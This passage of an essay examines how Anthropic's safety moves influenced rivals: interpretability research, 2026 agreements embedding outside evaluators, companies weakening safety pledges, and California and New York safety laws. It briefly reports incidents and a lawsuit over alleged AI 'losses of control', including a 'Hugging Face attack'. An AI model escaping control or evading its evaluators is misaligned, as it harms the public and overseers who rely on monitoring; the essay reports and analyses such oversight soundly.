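Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is a clearer case of one company's research encouraging research at others. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a small model's internal activity into parts that people can often understand. A separate group had posted similar results a few weeks earlier. OpenAI applied the tool to GPT-4 in 2024, and Google DeepMind released a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. Both companies had reason to do this work rather than free-ride on Anthropic's, because a first result often makes the next project look more worthwhile and each company needs to study its own models.

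This partly answers Matuschak's question about why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. It is less clear whether models became safer as a result. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after a simpler method did better at detecting harmful requests. In both cases the research spread before Anthropic had a large market share. Revenue can pay for more research, but rivals can use a good paper from a small company as easily as one from a large company.

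### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's market strength was most likely to influence a rival in September 2026, when its annualised revenue exceeded OpenAI's. On 12 September, alongside his essay on slowing down, Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic's systems. They would check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026), Altman called the commitment "a great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would do the same.

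Outside scrutiny had been growing before then. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its earlier use of independent testers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with evaluators after a series of incidents that summer. Amodei was also under pressure, since worried researchers had left before his essay appeared.

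OpenAI moved away from the wording of Altman's promise later that month. The principles it published called for "proportionate" access within legal, security and intellectual property limits, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible by 8 October.

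The agreements that followed differ considerably. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and OpenAI's come from Mowshowitz's description in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
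|---|---|---|
| Duration | Pledged as permanent | First projects are pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Access to systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Models, data and documents agreed for each project; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

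OpenAI also limits assessors' access to staff. It selects whom Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Staff may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, citing mishandling of sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

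Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but says they don't meet Altman's commitment. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was one of the main purposes of Amodei's proposal.

Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators also have weaknesses. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons part of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

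The accidents made Altman ready to promise something, and Anthropic's move is probably why he promised "employee-like" access. Politics seems to have mattered more by November. OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord and announced them in the same week that California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other alleged losses of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord also brought in Google, Meta and xAI, which Anthropic's example hadn't done by itself. Companies competing for reputation gain more from a widely publicised promise than from contract terms that few people read, and OpenAI's behaviour fits that pattern. The promise still has some value, because critics and former staff can now hold OpenAI to it.

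### Standards that fell together

Companies that adopt a rival's safeguards can also follow when that rival weakens them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy had similar language from the start, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee. These clauses give each company a reason to weaken its safeguards if the other does.

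Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, citing a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that no company could put in place alone. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) places the decision in a wider retreat under commercial pressure and notes that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

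The staff member's post argues that the old policy only seemed binding. Readers of the post on LessWrong disagreed about whether earlier descriptions of such policies had promised that a company would delay even if others did not, or were mainly meant to lead to regulation. Under the first reading, Anthropic stopped following the example it had set, while under the second it gave up a promise that depended on government action that never came.

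Anthropic dropped its pledge while it was rapidly gaining business customers, so commercial success didn't prevent the change. GovAI worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it also hoped they would copy Anthropic's new risk reports. OpenAI's training pauses later that year suggest that it didn't simply follow Anthropic in weakening its commitments, but those pauses came after its own accidents.

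### Influence on the law

A law can make rivals adopt safety practices even if they care little about their reputation. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Anthropic asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred, and legislators adopted several. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* describes the amendments as an attempt to ease fears that the bill would stifle innovation. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

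Critics say Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave it only lukewarm support. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* includes this complaint in its satire. Defenders can reply that the changes made the bill easier to pass and that Anthropic went further than its main competitor. Both readings fit the facts, because the bill was vetoed and nobody knows whether the amendments would have reduced safety. Tegmark makes a broader criticism, that AI companies stalled regulation for years and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

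Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped inform both laws and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. That is plausible, since legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. But SB 53 also drew on an expert report that Newsom had commissioned after vetoing an earlier bill, so Anthropic's support was only one influence.

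These laws mostly require a developer to have a policy, and leave much of the policy's content up to the developer. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. A critic could add that endorsing the law required little of Anthropic, because it already published a framework. The law is still more useful than a voluntary policy when a careless company would otherwise publish nothing.

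Anthropic concedes that safety has yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. The September agreement among AI executives to slow down is voluntary. Market success may make Anthropic less persuasive in Washington, because rules proposed by a leading company look like an attempt to protect itself from competition. In February 2026, Altman accused Anthropic of wanting to "write the rules themselves", according to Transformer. Critics called the September agreement a cartel, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

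A developer can also spend revenue directly on politics. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes well-funded opposing groups, one of them Meta's, that favour industry-friendly rules, though it doubts that similar spending by the cryptocurrency industry swung elections. Extra resources would buy a cautious developer political influence only to the extent that richer rivals didn't outspend it.
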